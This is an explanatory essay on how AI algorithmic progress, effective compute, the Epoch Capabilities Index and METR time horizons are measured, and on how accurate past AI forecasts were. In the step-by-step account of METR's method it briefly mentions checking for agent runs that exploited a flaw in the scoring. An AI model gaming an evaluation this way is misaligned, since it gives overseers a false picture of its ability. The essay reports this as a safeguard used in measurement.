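One way to look for the missing factor is to undo the improvements one at a time. Hans Gundlach and his co-authors, most of them at MIT, did this with a small transformer of 3.6 million parameters in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. After each change, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Component | Change | Gain |
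|---|---|---|
| Rescaling of signals inside the network | After each layer → before it | 1.87× |
| Rule for adjusting the parameters | SGD → AdamW | 1.67× |
| Marking of token order | Sinusoidal → rotary | 1.44× |
| Activation function | GeLU → SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Learning-rate schedule | Three common versions | under 1.05× |

These gains are small, and they overlap. Multiplying the separate gains from four changes made since 2017 gives 3.55×, but a model with all four reversed needed only 1.33× the compute. The team also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×. Gundlach and his co-authors compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would run worse there than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit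 it, so swapping engines exaggerates what the modern engine contributed.

Including published estimates for mixture of experts (2×), better datasets (3×) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6×) brings the total efficiency gain to about 76×. This is far below the 22,000× that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had inferred for 2012 to 2023.

### Gains that grow with compute

The team's explanation is that a few improvements help more in larger training runs. The compute-equivalent gain f is then a function of compute, f(C), rather than a single number.

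To test this, they trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes and fitted a power law to each. Above an assumed floor of 1.9, loss fell with compute C as C^−0.093 for the transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM. To match what a transformer gains from ten times the compute, an LSTM needs its compute multiplied by about 24 (10^(0.093/0.067)). The transformer's advantage grows roughly 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. In the experiments, it rose from 7.9× to 29×. Most later changes showed no such pattern. With the four changes reversed, the transformer's loss fell as C^−0.089, close to the modern transformer's rate.

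Correcting Kaplan and colleagues' rule for splitting compute, which starves large models of data, also became more valuable with scale. Gundlach's team took Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law as true and derived the gain from switching to the better split:

f(C) = 1.85 × 10⁻²⁰ × C × (28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.34/C^0.0756)^6.512

The term in brackets is how far the loss under Kaplan's rule is above the floor. The rest of the formula compares C with the compute that the better split would need to reach the same loss.

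| Compute (FLOP) | Tokens per parameter under Kaplan's rule | Gain from the better split |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 8 | 1.2× |
| 10²² | 1 | 3.4× |
| 4 × 10²⁴ | 0.06 | 31× |

The mistake was almost harmless at 10²⁰ FLOP, which helps explain why it lasted until 2022. The formula also assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

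The team then extrapolated all the results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, its figure for the compute of notable models in 2023. It calculated each change's share of the total efficiency gain as a share of the logarithm of that gain.

| Change | Gain | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer sized by Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6× | 12% |
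| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

Two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000×, and the team suggests that better data, untested innovations or errors in the exponents could explain the difference.

### The choice of reference method

Scale-dependence also makes the yearly rate of efficiency growth depend on the baseline. Suppose a developer trains a mixture-of-experts transformer every year, with the same design but more compute each time. Its efficiency grows about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at 2× that of an ordinary transformer, which is a growth rate of zero.

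Both figures are correct, so a forecaster who quotes a rate of algorithmic progress should say which older method it is measured against and at what level of compute. Fast progress relative to an LSTM doesn't help a developer who already uses transformers.

### A long extrapolation

The largest transformers in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure extends the LSTM line by about five orders of magnitude. Even with the line held fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a 25% smaller gap between the two exponents would lower the total from 3,360× to 485×, and a 25% larger gap would raise it to 35,860×.

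The total in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* has also changed between versions. Epoch AI cited a figure of over 20,000× at 10²³ FLOP from an early version. The 2026 conference abstract gives 6,930×, and the latest version gives 3,360×. The share due to scale-dependent changes is steadier, at close to 90% in both later versions.

Better settings might also narrow the gap between the LSTM and the transformer, since researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs. On the other hand, the reconstruction's 2× gain from mixture of experts may be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which this gain grows with compute, reaching 7× at 10²² FLOP in one and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other.

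The evidence that efficiency gains depend on scale seems much stronger than the evidence for how much they depend on it. Scale-dependence also explains less of the GPT-2 puzzle than the 88% suggests, because GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the largest gain, from switching to transformers, doesn't apply. DeepSeek-V3's chip-hours imply training compute of around 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At that scale, the better split gives a gain of about 31×, and multiplying by 2× for mixture of experts and 1.3× for smaller changes brings the total to roughly 80×.

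### Better data

Beren Millidge thinks most of the remainder comes from data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3's developers gave it large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-written training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion. Millidge presented this view as an informed impression and proposed testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data, with compute held fixed.

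Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran an experiment of this kind. They chose a public training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to the one used for OLMo 2, an openly documented model. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered scrape of the wider web. Losses on different datasets aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

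Better data alone gave a 12.0× gain over the six years, and better recipes alone gave 3.7×. Together they gave 1.57× a year, which compounds to about 15×. Multiplying the separate gains gives 44×, which overstates the total, as it did in the component tests.

Data may matter less than this for the largest models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from carefully chosen text, whereas a large one may do better with more text of lower quality. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute but hurt once compute was high enough. If this pattern holds, the gains from selecting text shrink with scale, while the transformer's advantage grows. Patel and Han also think their method undervalues recipes, because much research on model design went into keeping very large runs stable, which isn't necessary for small runs.

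How much of the gain comes from better data also depends on what is measured. Datasets full of educational text help with exam questions more than with predicting an arbitrary web page. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues measured loss on fixed texts, so better data probably explains less of their 22,000× efficiency gain than it does of progress on benchmarks.

Multiplying the earlier 80× by 12× for data gives an efficiency gain of around 1,000× between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, or 3.3× a year. This estimate is crude, since overlap between the gains would lower it and a larger benefit from mixture of experts would raise it. Still, the annual rate is close to the 3× usually estimated for pre-training, and the total is far below a million. Ho's 10× a year includes post-training and describes recent progress, so much of the puzzle probably comes from applying it to every year since 2019.

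### Distillation

Distillation can produce very large apparent gains, because the usual count leaves out the compute used for the larger teacher model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. That looks like a gain of more than 30×.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks distillation is the main reason the cost of running a model of given quality falls about 3× a year. As the best models improve, so do the small models distilled from them, which then pass levels that once required a larger model. He is far more sceptical about efficiency gains in training. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he estimates that all improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, together account for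 a gain of less than 10×.

As a check, he considers nanochat, a small training project by the programmer Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, whereas GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train. Byrnes guesses how the 600-fold saving might break down:

- 6× from cheaper hardware
- 5× from better learning methods
- 2.5× from software that uses the chips more efficiently
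- 8× from better data

Only the learning methods and the data reduce the number of operations, by 40× over seven years, or 1.7× a year. The split is a guess, but the 600× limits how large the parts can be. The software gains are also limited, because utilisation cannot exceed 100%, and they are easy to count twice. If a larger cluster lowers utilisation from 60% to 40% and engineers restore it, the gain is real, but the growth in compute already includes it.

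### Differences between developers

Some apparent progress over time may be a difference between companies. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They excluded reasoning models and used scores on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. Their regression splits each score, converted to log-odds, into contributions from training compute, release period and developer, plus a remainder specific to the model.

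A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds. Releasing a model in the last period instead of the first adds 0.692, as much as multiplying compute by 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5. Mertens and colleagues treat this as progress shared by all developers. Some differences between developers were much larger. Microsoft, whose small Phi models Millidge cites as an example of good data, got about 60 times as much from its compute as small developers did, and DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. Even within one company, after allowing for release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

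Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to compute. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the top score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the developer 0.3, while model-specific factors subtracted 1.3.

That share is uncertain because it depends on compute figures for models whose developers disclose little. Mertens and colleagues used estimates from a website that put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but Epoch AI's estimate is 19 times lower. With Epoch AI's figure and the same slope, compute would contribute about 1.9 of the 2.5, which is still most of the rise. They also repeated the analysis without the website's figures. DeepSeek-V3 was then the top model, and compute again contributed most, at +1.5. But they used about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, and its 2.788 million chip-hours could have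 supplied at most 2 × 10²⁵, even at the H100's full 8-bit speed. Perhaps they counted all of its parameters instead of only those active for each token. With 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead, compute's contribution falls to about 0.6, slightly less than that of shared progress.

Efficiency clearly mattered below the frontier. The compute that major developers needed to score 15% (after correcting for guesswork) fell 50-fold during the period, and about 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included. Mertens and colleagues count good datasets and teacher models as part of a developer's "secret sauce", so these reductions include the effects of data and distillation.

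They also tested for scale-dependence, which should make the benefit of extra compute rise over time. The estimated benefit rose by about a quarter, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out no change. The test is weak evidence for or against Gundlach's result, because the data begin in late 2022, after the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla correction. Ho and colleagues face a similar problem with their combined benchmark score, because they assume that better methods add the same amount at every level of compute. Testing this assumption would require models of the same generation trained at very different scales.

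### What is left after compute

Economists have a similar problem with productivity. They subtract the contributions of labour and capital from economic growth and treat the remainder, known as the Solow residual, as productivity growth, although it also contains measurement errors and anything else they left out. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress the same way. They assume that capability C equals algorithmic efficiency A times training compute T, and calculate A as C/T. Better data, distillation and errors in the compute estimates all end up in A.

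Scale-dependence causes a deeper problem, because part of the gain requires both better methods and more compute. Suppose developers adopt a new method in year 0 and never improve it. Its gain over the old method is 2× at one unit of compute and grows by a factor of 3.2 with every tenfold increase in compute. Compute grows tenfold a year for two years, then stops growing.

| Year | Compute | Gain over the old method | Effective compute |
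|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2× | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 6.3× | 63 |
| 2 | 100 | 20× | 2,000 |
| 3 | 100 | 20× | 2,000 |

Effective compute rises 1,000-fold in two years. The usual calculation attributes 100× to compute and the other 10×, or 3.2× a year, to algorithmic progress, although nobody invented anything after year 0. The extra compute would have produced only 100× growth with the old method, and the new method would have produced no growth without the extra compute. The last factor of ten requires both the new method and the extra compute, so any division of it between them is arbitrary.

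In year 3, measured algorithmic progress drops from 3.2× to nothing. A forecaster who held compute flat but extended the efficiency trend would have expected effective compute of 6,300. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, in which better algorithms (A) raise capability (C) only until A reaches the level of compute (T). If compute stays fixed, capability cannot exceed T², however good the algorithms become.

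Past progress at a fixed scale suggests a milder version of the same prediction. Using the early version of Gundlach's results, Forethought compares an efficiency gain of 21,400× as compute actually grew with a gain of 155× for training runs held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of the 155× came from the transformer, and there is no guarantee of another invention like it.

The past may still be a poor guide to what would happen if compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large scales because growing compute made those methods useful. With compute fixed, researchers would have more reason to look for improvements that work at the scale they have. Some evidence suggests that progress does not depend entirely on larger training runs. Ho observed in February 2026 that AI had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute,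 and he thinks better data is the more likely explanation. If he is right, a halt in compute growth would slow efficiency gains but not end them, at least while developers could still find or make better data.

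## Combining the trends and relating them to what models can do

Forecasters multiply growth in compute by growth in efficiency to get growth in effective compute. If training compute grows 5× a year and efficiency 3×, effective compute grows 15× a year, or 1.2 orders of magnitude.

The 3× is a central estimate for pre-training. The range for all of training runs from 2× to 50×, and the choice changes the total a great deal:

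| Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute per year | OOM per year | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10× | 1.0 | 1,000× |
| 3× | 15× | 1.2 | 3,400× |
| 10× | 50× | 1.7 | 125,000× |
| 50× | 250× | 2.4 | 16 million× |

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, popularised this calculation in 2024. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues also use it in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), multiplying 1.5× a year for computing power per dollar, 2.5× for spending on hardware and 3× for efficiency. The product is 11.25×, which they round down to 10× to be cautious. Their figure is lower than 15× mainly because they use the growth in compute over the past decade, a little under 4× a year, while the 15× figure uses the 5× growth for language models since 2020. Over ten years, 10× a year compounds to a factor of 10 billion, and 15× a year to almost 600 billion.

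### Counting the same gain twice

The multiplication can give the wrong result if efficiency gains depend on scale. The experiments with older designs suggest that some do, because a transformer's loss falls faster with compute than an LSTM's. According to the fitted curves, increasing a transformer's compute 7 times improves its loss as much as increasing an LSTM's compute 15 times (15^(0.067/0.093) ≈ 7).

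Suppose a forecaster's 3× comes from comparing new models with LSTMs. The resulting 15× is then an amount of LSTM compute. If the forecaster uses a transformer's scaling curve to work out what 15× would achieve, they count the transformer's advantage twice, first in the efficiency rate and again in the steeper curve. The correct input to that curve is 7×. Using 15× instead would inflate effective compute about tenfold over three years.

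Forecasters who use a scaling curve to convert compute into ability can avoid a mismatch by measuring efficiency against the same method the curve describes. Such a mismatch is easier to recognise than to correct, because published efficiency rates mix several baselines.

### One score from many benchmarks

Effective compute is useful to a forecaster only if it helps predict what models can do, and checking this requires a measure of ability that works over many years. Single benchmarks don't last long enough. GPT-2 would score zero on a hard mathematics test, and recent models get nearly everything right on the older tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many benchmarks into one scale, using a formula that Ho and colleagues developed for their combined benchmark score:

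score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%.

Software searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the scores. This works because some models have taken several of the same tests. Suppose α is 1 for two tests, and a model scores 88% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one. The hard test is then two units more difficult. If a second model scores 73% on the easy test, its ability is one unit above that test's difficulty. If a third model scores 50% on the hard test, its ability is two units above the easy test's difficulty. The third model is therefore one unit more capable than the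 second, although they have no test in common. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, since adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the gap between them. Because the zero is arbitrary, a score of 174 rather than 150 doesn't mean that a model is 16% more capable.

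According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year. Going from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score to GPT-5's would take about 17 months at 14 points a year and 40 months at 6.

Progress may have sped up again in 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174, five points above the previous record. Growth of 14 points a year from GPT-5 in August 2025 would have reached only about 168. One model is weak evidence of a new trend, but scores on AECI, an index that tracks Anthropic's models, also suggest an acceleration. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR thinks AI itself probably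 drove much of that acceleration, though it cited no decisive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

### Measuring ability in human time

An ECI score has no everyday meaning, whereas METR's time horizon expresses ability in hours of skilled human work. METR estimates it in four steps:

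1. Pay professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt each task, and take the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people took 1, 2 and 4 hours, the result is 2 hours. Some tasks have no reliable timings, so METR uses expert estimates for those.
2. Have an AI agent, meaning a model equipped with software tools, attempt each task six times. Check for runs in which it exploited a flaw in the scoring.
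3. Fit an S-shaped curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. Read off the task length at which the curve passes through 50%.

The curve has almost the same form as the one behind the ECI, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task and h is the model's 50% horizon. If α is 1, the odds of success are h/t. A model with a 2-hour horizon would then have odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, on a 30-minute task, so its 80% horizon would be 30 minutes. On an 8-hour task, its odds would be 1 to 4, or 20%.

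A horizon of 2 hours refers to tasks that take people about 2 hours. The human times come from people new to the task, so someone who already knew the code would often be faster. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and a model can be much more reliable on some than on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

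METR's original analysis, published in March 2025, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The leading model at the time had a horizon of about an hour. Later estimates are faster:

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3× |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9× |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5× |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10× |

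The two middle rows come from ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*.

By early 2026, METR's tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best models precisely. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the set contained few very long tasks and that METR often had to guess how long those would take a person. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

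In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) responded to this with longer and harder tasks. They found that horizons now double about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. As a rough check, going from 1 hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 takes 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. The two end points come from different sets of tasks, so the small difference from 3.6 isn't surprising.

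The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. An error that affects every task equally does not change the growth rate. The doubling time would be wrong if METR had used stronger professionals for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether it had.

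Equal proportional increases in the time horizon may also represent unequal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models, letting the data determine how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needed much less improvement to extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

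### The speed-up of 2024

The ECI and the time horizon both started rising faster around 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether this was a real change by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and checking how well they predict the next six months. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures tested: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. A pair of straight lines fitted best, one for reasoning models and one for the others. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as steeply. Several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

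The timing matches less closely. When Ho and colleagues looked for a change in the trend of their own scores, they found that the rate of improvement nearly doubled from April 2024, five months before OpenAI's first reasoning models. In simulations where progress never sped up, their method still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, proposes that part of the speed-up comes from the tests. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. Adding them gives those skills more weight in a combined score. METR's task set has a similar problem because it combines very short tasks with longer ones, and the horizon trend bends at about the point where models moved from one kind to the other. If the tests do account for part of the speed-up in both measures,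 the measures share a flaw and so don't confirm each other.

Epoch AI's fourth measure could help decide between these explanations, because it uses a single coding benchmark, WeirdML, throughout. WeirdML showed no speed-up, as Lewis's explanation predicts. But it allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on, and it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Lewis considers the case far from conclusive. There is strong separate evidence that reasoning models were a real advance. GPT-5, for example, achieved its results with less training compute than GPT-4.5. But the size of the change in slope, from 6 points a year to 14, is less certain.

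### How well effective compute predicts ability

On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Scores rise by 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural log of compute, so effective compute growing 15× a year should add 0.45 units a year (0.168 × ln 15). The most capable models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. If efficiency had grown 2× a year, the predicted gain would have been 0.39 units, and at 50× it would have been 0.93, both outside the interval.

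Effective compute predicts the average rate fairly well, but partly by luck. The calculation uses the 5× growth in compute for the largest training runs, but the most capable models after GPT-4 mostly used far less compute than that trend implies. Efficiency must have grown faster than the calculation's 3× to make up the difference.

Individual models are a harder test. The next table starts from GPT-4 and predicts the rise in ability by two later OpenAI models, using Epoch AI's compute estimates and an efficiency gain of 3× a year:

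| | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Released | February 2025 | August 2025 |
| Training compute relative to GPT-4 | 10× | less than 10× |
| Predicted rise from compute | 0.39 | less than 0.39 |
| Predicted rise from efficiency | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Total predicted rise | 0.75 | less than 0.83 |
| Actual rise | 0.49 | 1.05 |

The prediction is much too high for GPT-4.5 and too low for GPT-5. The estimate of GPT-4's compute is speculative, but correcting it would move both predictions in the same direction, so it could not fix both. From GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, the method predicts a rise of at most 0.08 units, but the actual rise was 0.56. Efficiency alone would have to improve 28-fold in under six months to explain that rise.

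The first of two changes that weakened the link was the improvement in post-training that put GPT-5 ahead of GPT-4.5. In the effective-compute calculation, this appears as a sudden jump in efficiency, which a steady yearly rate can't represent.

The second was computation spent while answering. A reasoning model that writes more intermediate steps usually does better on hard problems, so one trained model can have several scores. Ho and colleagues' table lists some models with a setting, such as "Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64K thinking)". Changing that setting doesn't change training compute or training efficiency, so effective compute cannot explain the difference between a model's scores at two settings.

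It is hard to say how much each change contributed, because developers made both within a few months of each other. A forecaster could try to convert the compute used for post-training and answering into an equivalent amount of pre-training compute, but the conversion rate would depend on the task. The gains Epoch AI measured are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. Companies also specialise. Claude models do better on a software benchmark than their overall ability predicts and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models show the opposite pattern. Forecasts based on compute are therefore more reliable for average performance across many tasks than for any one skill.

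### Why a straight line need not mean steady usefulness

Plotted over time, the ECI looks like steady progress, while the time horizon curves sharply upwards. Yet the two contain much the same information. Ho and colleagues' ability score accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, and they fit this relationship:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

For GPT-5, the formula gives a time horizon of about 3 hours, not far from METR's 2 hours and 17 minutes. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the horizon by 40, so when ability rises by 0.55 units a year, the horizon grows 7.6× a year. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether ability grows linearly or exponentially with effective compute, and the answer depends partly on whether one measures ability in these units or by time horizon.

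Lewis argues that neither scale measures ability in equal steps. The spacing of ECI scores depends on the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI assumes for every benchmark, and other curves can fit the data equally well. It would also be odd to treat every added minute of time horizon as an equal gain in ability, because the update from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would then be a larger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The scales can still rank models reasonably well, but they can't show whether one improvement was twice as large as another.

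The value of a higher success rate depends on the job. An autopilot that is right 95% of the time is useless, because most of an autopilot's value comes from eliminating the last errors. But a system that proposed a correct scientific breakthrough once in twenty attempts would be extremely valuable. The same steady rise in ability could therefore bring no benefit for years in one job and large benefits immediately in another.

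Models that score well on benchmarks can still fall short at real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. METR's November tests found a similar weakness in work that calls for judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

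Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap by comparing 80% horizons inferred from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published for tasks inside their own companies. The inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This is consistent with METR's expectation that horizons across all economically valuable tasks differ by several orders of magnitude. If both kinds of horizon doubled every 3.6 months, OpenAI's internal horizon would trail the inferred one by about 18 months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the inferred one between June and October 2026. The lag would grow if that continued, though four months of data from one company is too little to establish a trend.

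## Checking forecasts against results

The second premise of the popular account is that AI did better than people had forecast. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI's dangers, makes the stronger claim that AI has "consistently surprised experts for over a decade". Part of its evidence is a 2021 contest in which forecasters badly underestimated progress on two tests. The contest covered four tests, and AI scored below the forecast on one of the other two. A fair check has to include the forecasts that were right or too high, and measure how wrong each one was.

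### Measuring surprise

1. Find a forecast with a date, a probability and a rule for deciding what counts as the result.
2. Find the probability, p, that the forecaster gave to what happened.
3. Convert it into bits: surprise = log₂(1/p).
4. Work out what a simple rule, such as "nothing changes" or "the trend continues", would have predicted from the data available at the time.

In 2022, a group of superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) gave a 2.3% probability to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as 2025, and a group of experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Surprise can be measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads and each further bit halves the probability. The result was a surprise of about 5.4 bits for the superforecasters and 3.5 bits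 for the experts.

- Superforecasters: log₂(1/0.023) = log₂ 43.5 ≈ 5.4 bits
- Experts: log₂(1/0.086) = log₂ 11.6 ≈ 3.5 bits

The gold medal was slightly more surprising to the superforecasters than five heads in a row from a fair coin. It counts as a surprise for both groups if the threshold is a forecast probability of 10% (3.3 bits), but only for the superforecasters if the threshold is 5% (4.3 bits).

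If AI had failed, the superforecasters' surprise would have been 0.03 bits. Weighting both outcomes by the forecasters' own probabilities gives an expected surprise of 0.16 bits, so their actual score of 5.4 bits is very bad, though a single miss can't show that a forecaster is poor.

To predict a number, such as a test score, forecasters give a probability distribution, and the usual measure is the percentile of that distribution at which the result fell. A result at the 95th percentile means that the forecaster gave a 5% chance to anything higher. If forecasters are well calibrated, events happen as often as their probabilities imply, and over many questions the results should spread evenly across the percentiles. If the results bunch near the top, their forecasts were too low.

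Comparing a missed forecast with a simple extrapolation of the trend helps explain the miss. If the trend would have given the right answer, the forecasters should have paid more attention to it. If the trend was wrong too, the pace probably changed.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four tests by 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each test had a prize pool of $5,000.

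| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| CIFAR-10, robust version (classifying images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

Chinchilla set the MMLU record. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that the 2022 results on both MATH and MMLU were in the far right tail of the forecasters' distributions, while the image and video results were less extreme.

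Hypermind's website may partly explain the miss on MMLU, because it limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part, later thought there was a 40% chance that his 90% interval would have included the MMLU result without this limit. The limit can't explain the miss on MATH. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, about $2,500 for a forecast made with software that didn't have the limit. The score that AI reached on MATH in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

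The size of the MATH miss was partly luck. Google published the 50.3% result, from its Minerva model, on the day the forecasts came due. The previous record was about 7%, so if the contest had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The longer-range forecasts are better evidence because they depend less on the exact date. Forecasters had expected a score of about 52% in June 2025, and AI almost reached it three years early.

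MATH was new in 2021, so forecasters had no trend to extend. Assuming no change would have given a forecast of about 7%, which was further from the result than their forecasts were. They might have done better by looking at how scores on other new tests had changed. On LAMBADA, an earlier language test, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release.

### Better forecasts a year later

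In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH record rose to 69.6%, which was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. Both were well within the range he expected. Metaculus, a website that combines many users' predictions, did slightly better.

Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but were again far too low on MMLU, although they had a month longer than Steinhardt. Their median MMLU forecast in July was 72.5%, below the 74.2% that Steinhardt had calculated would come from combining the strengths of two existing models. This looks more like poor forecasting than an unforeseeable result, since a year of research seemed likely to improve on what was already possible.

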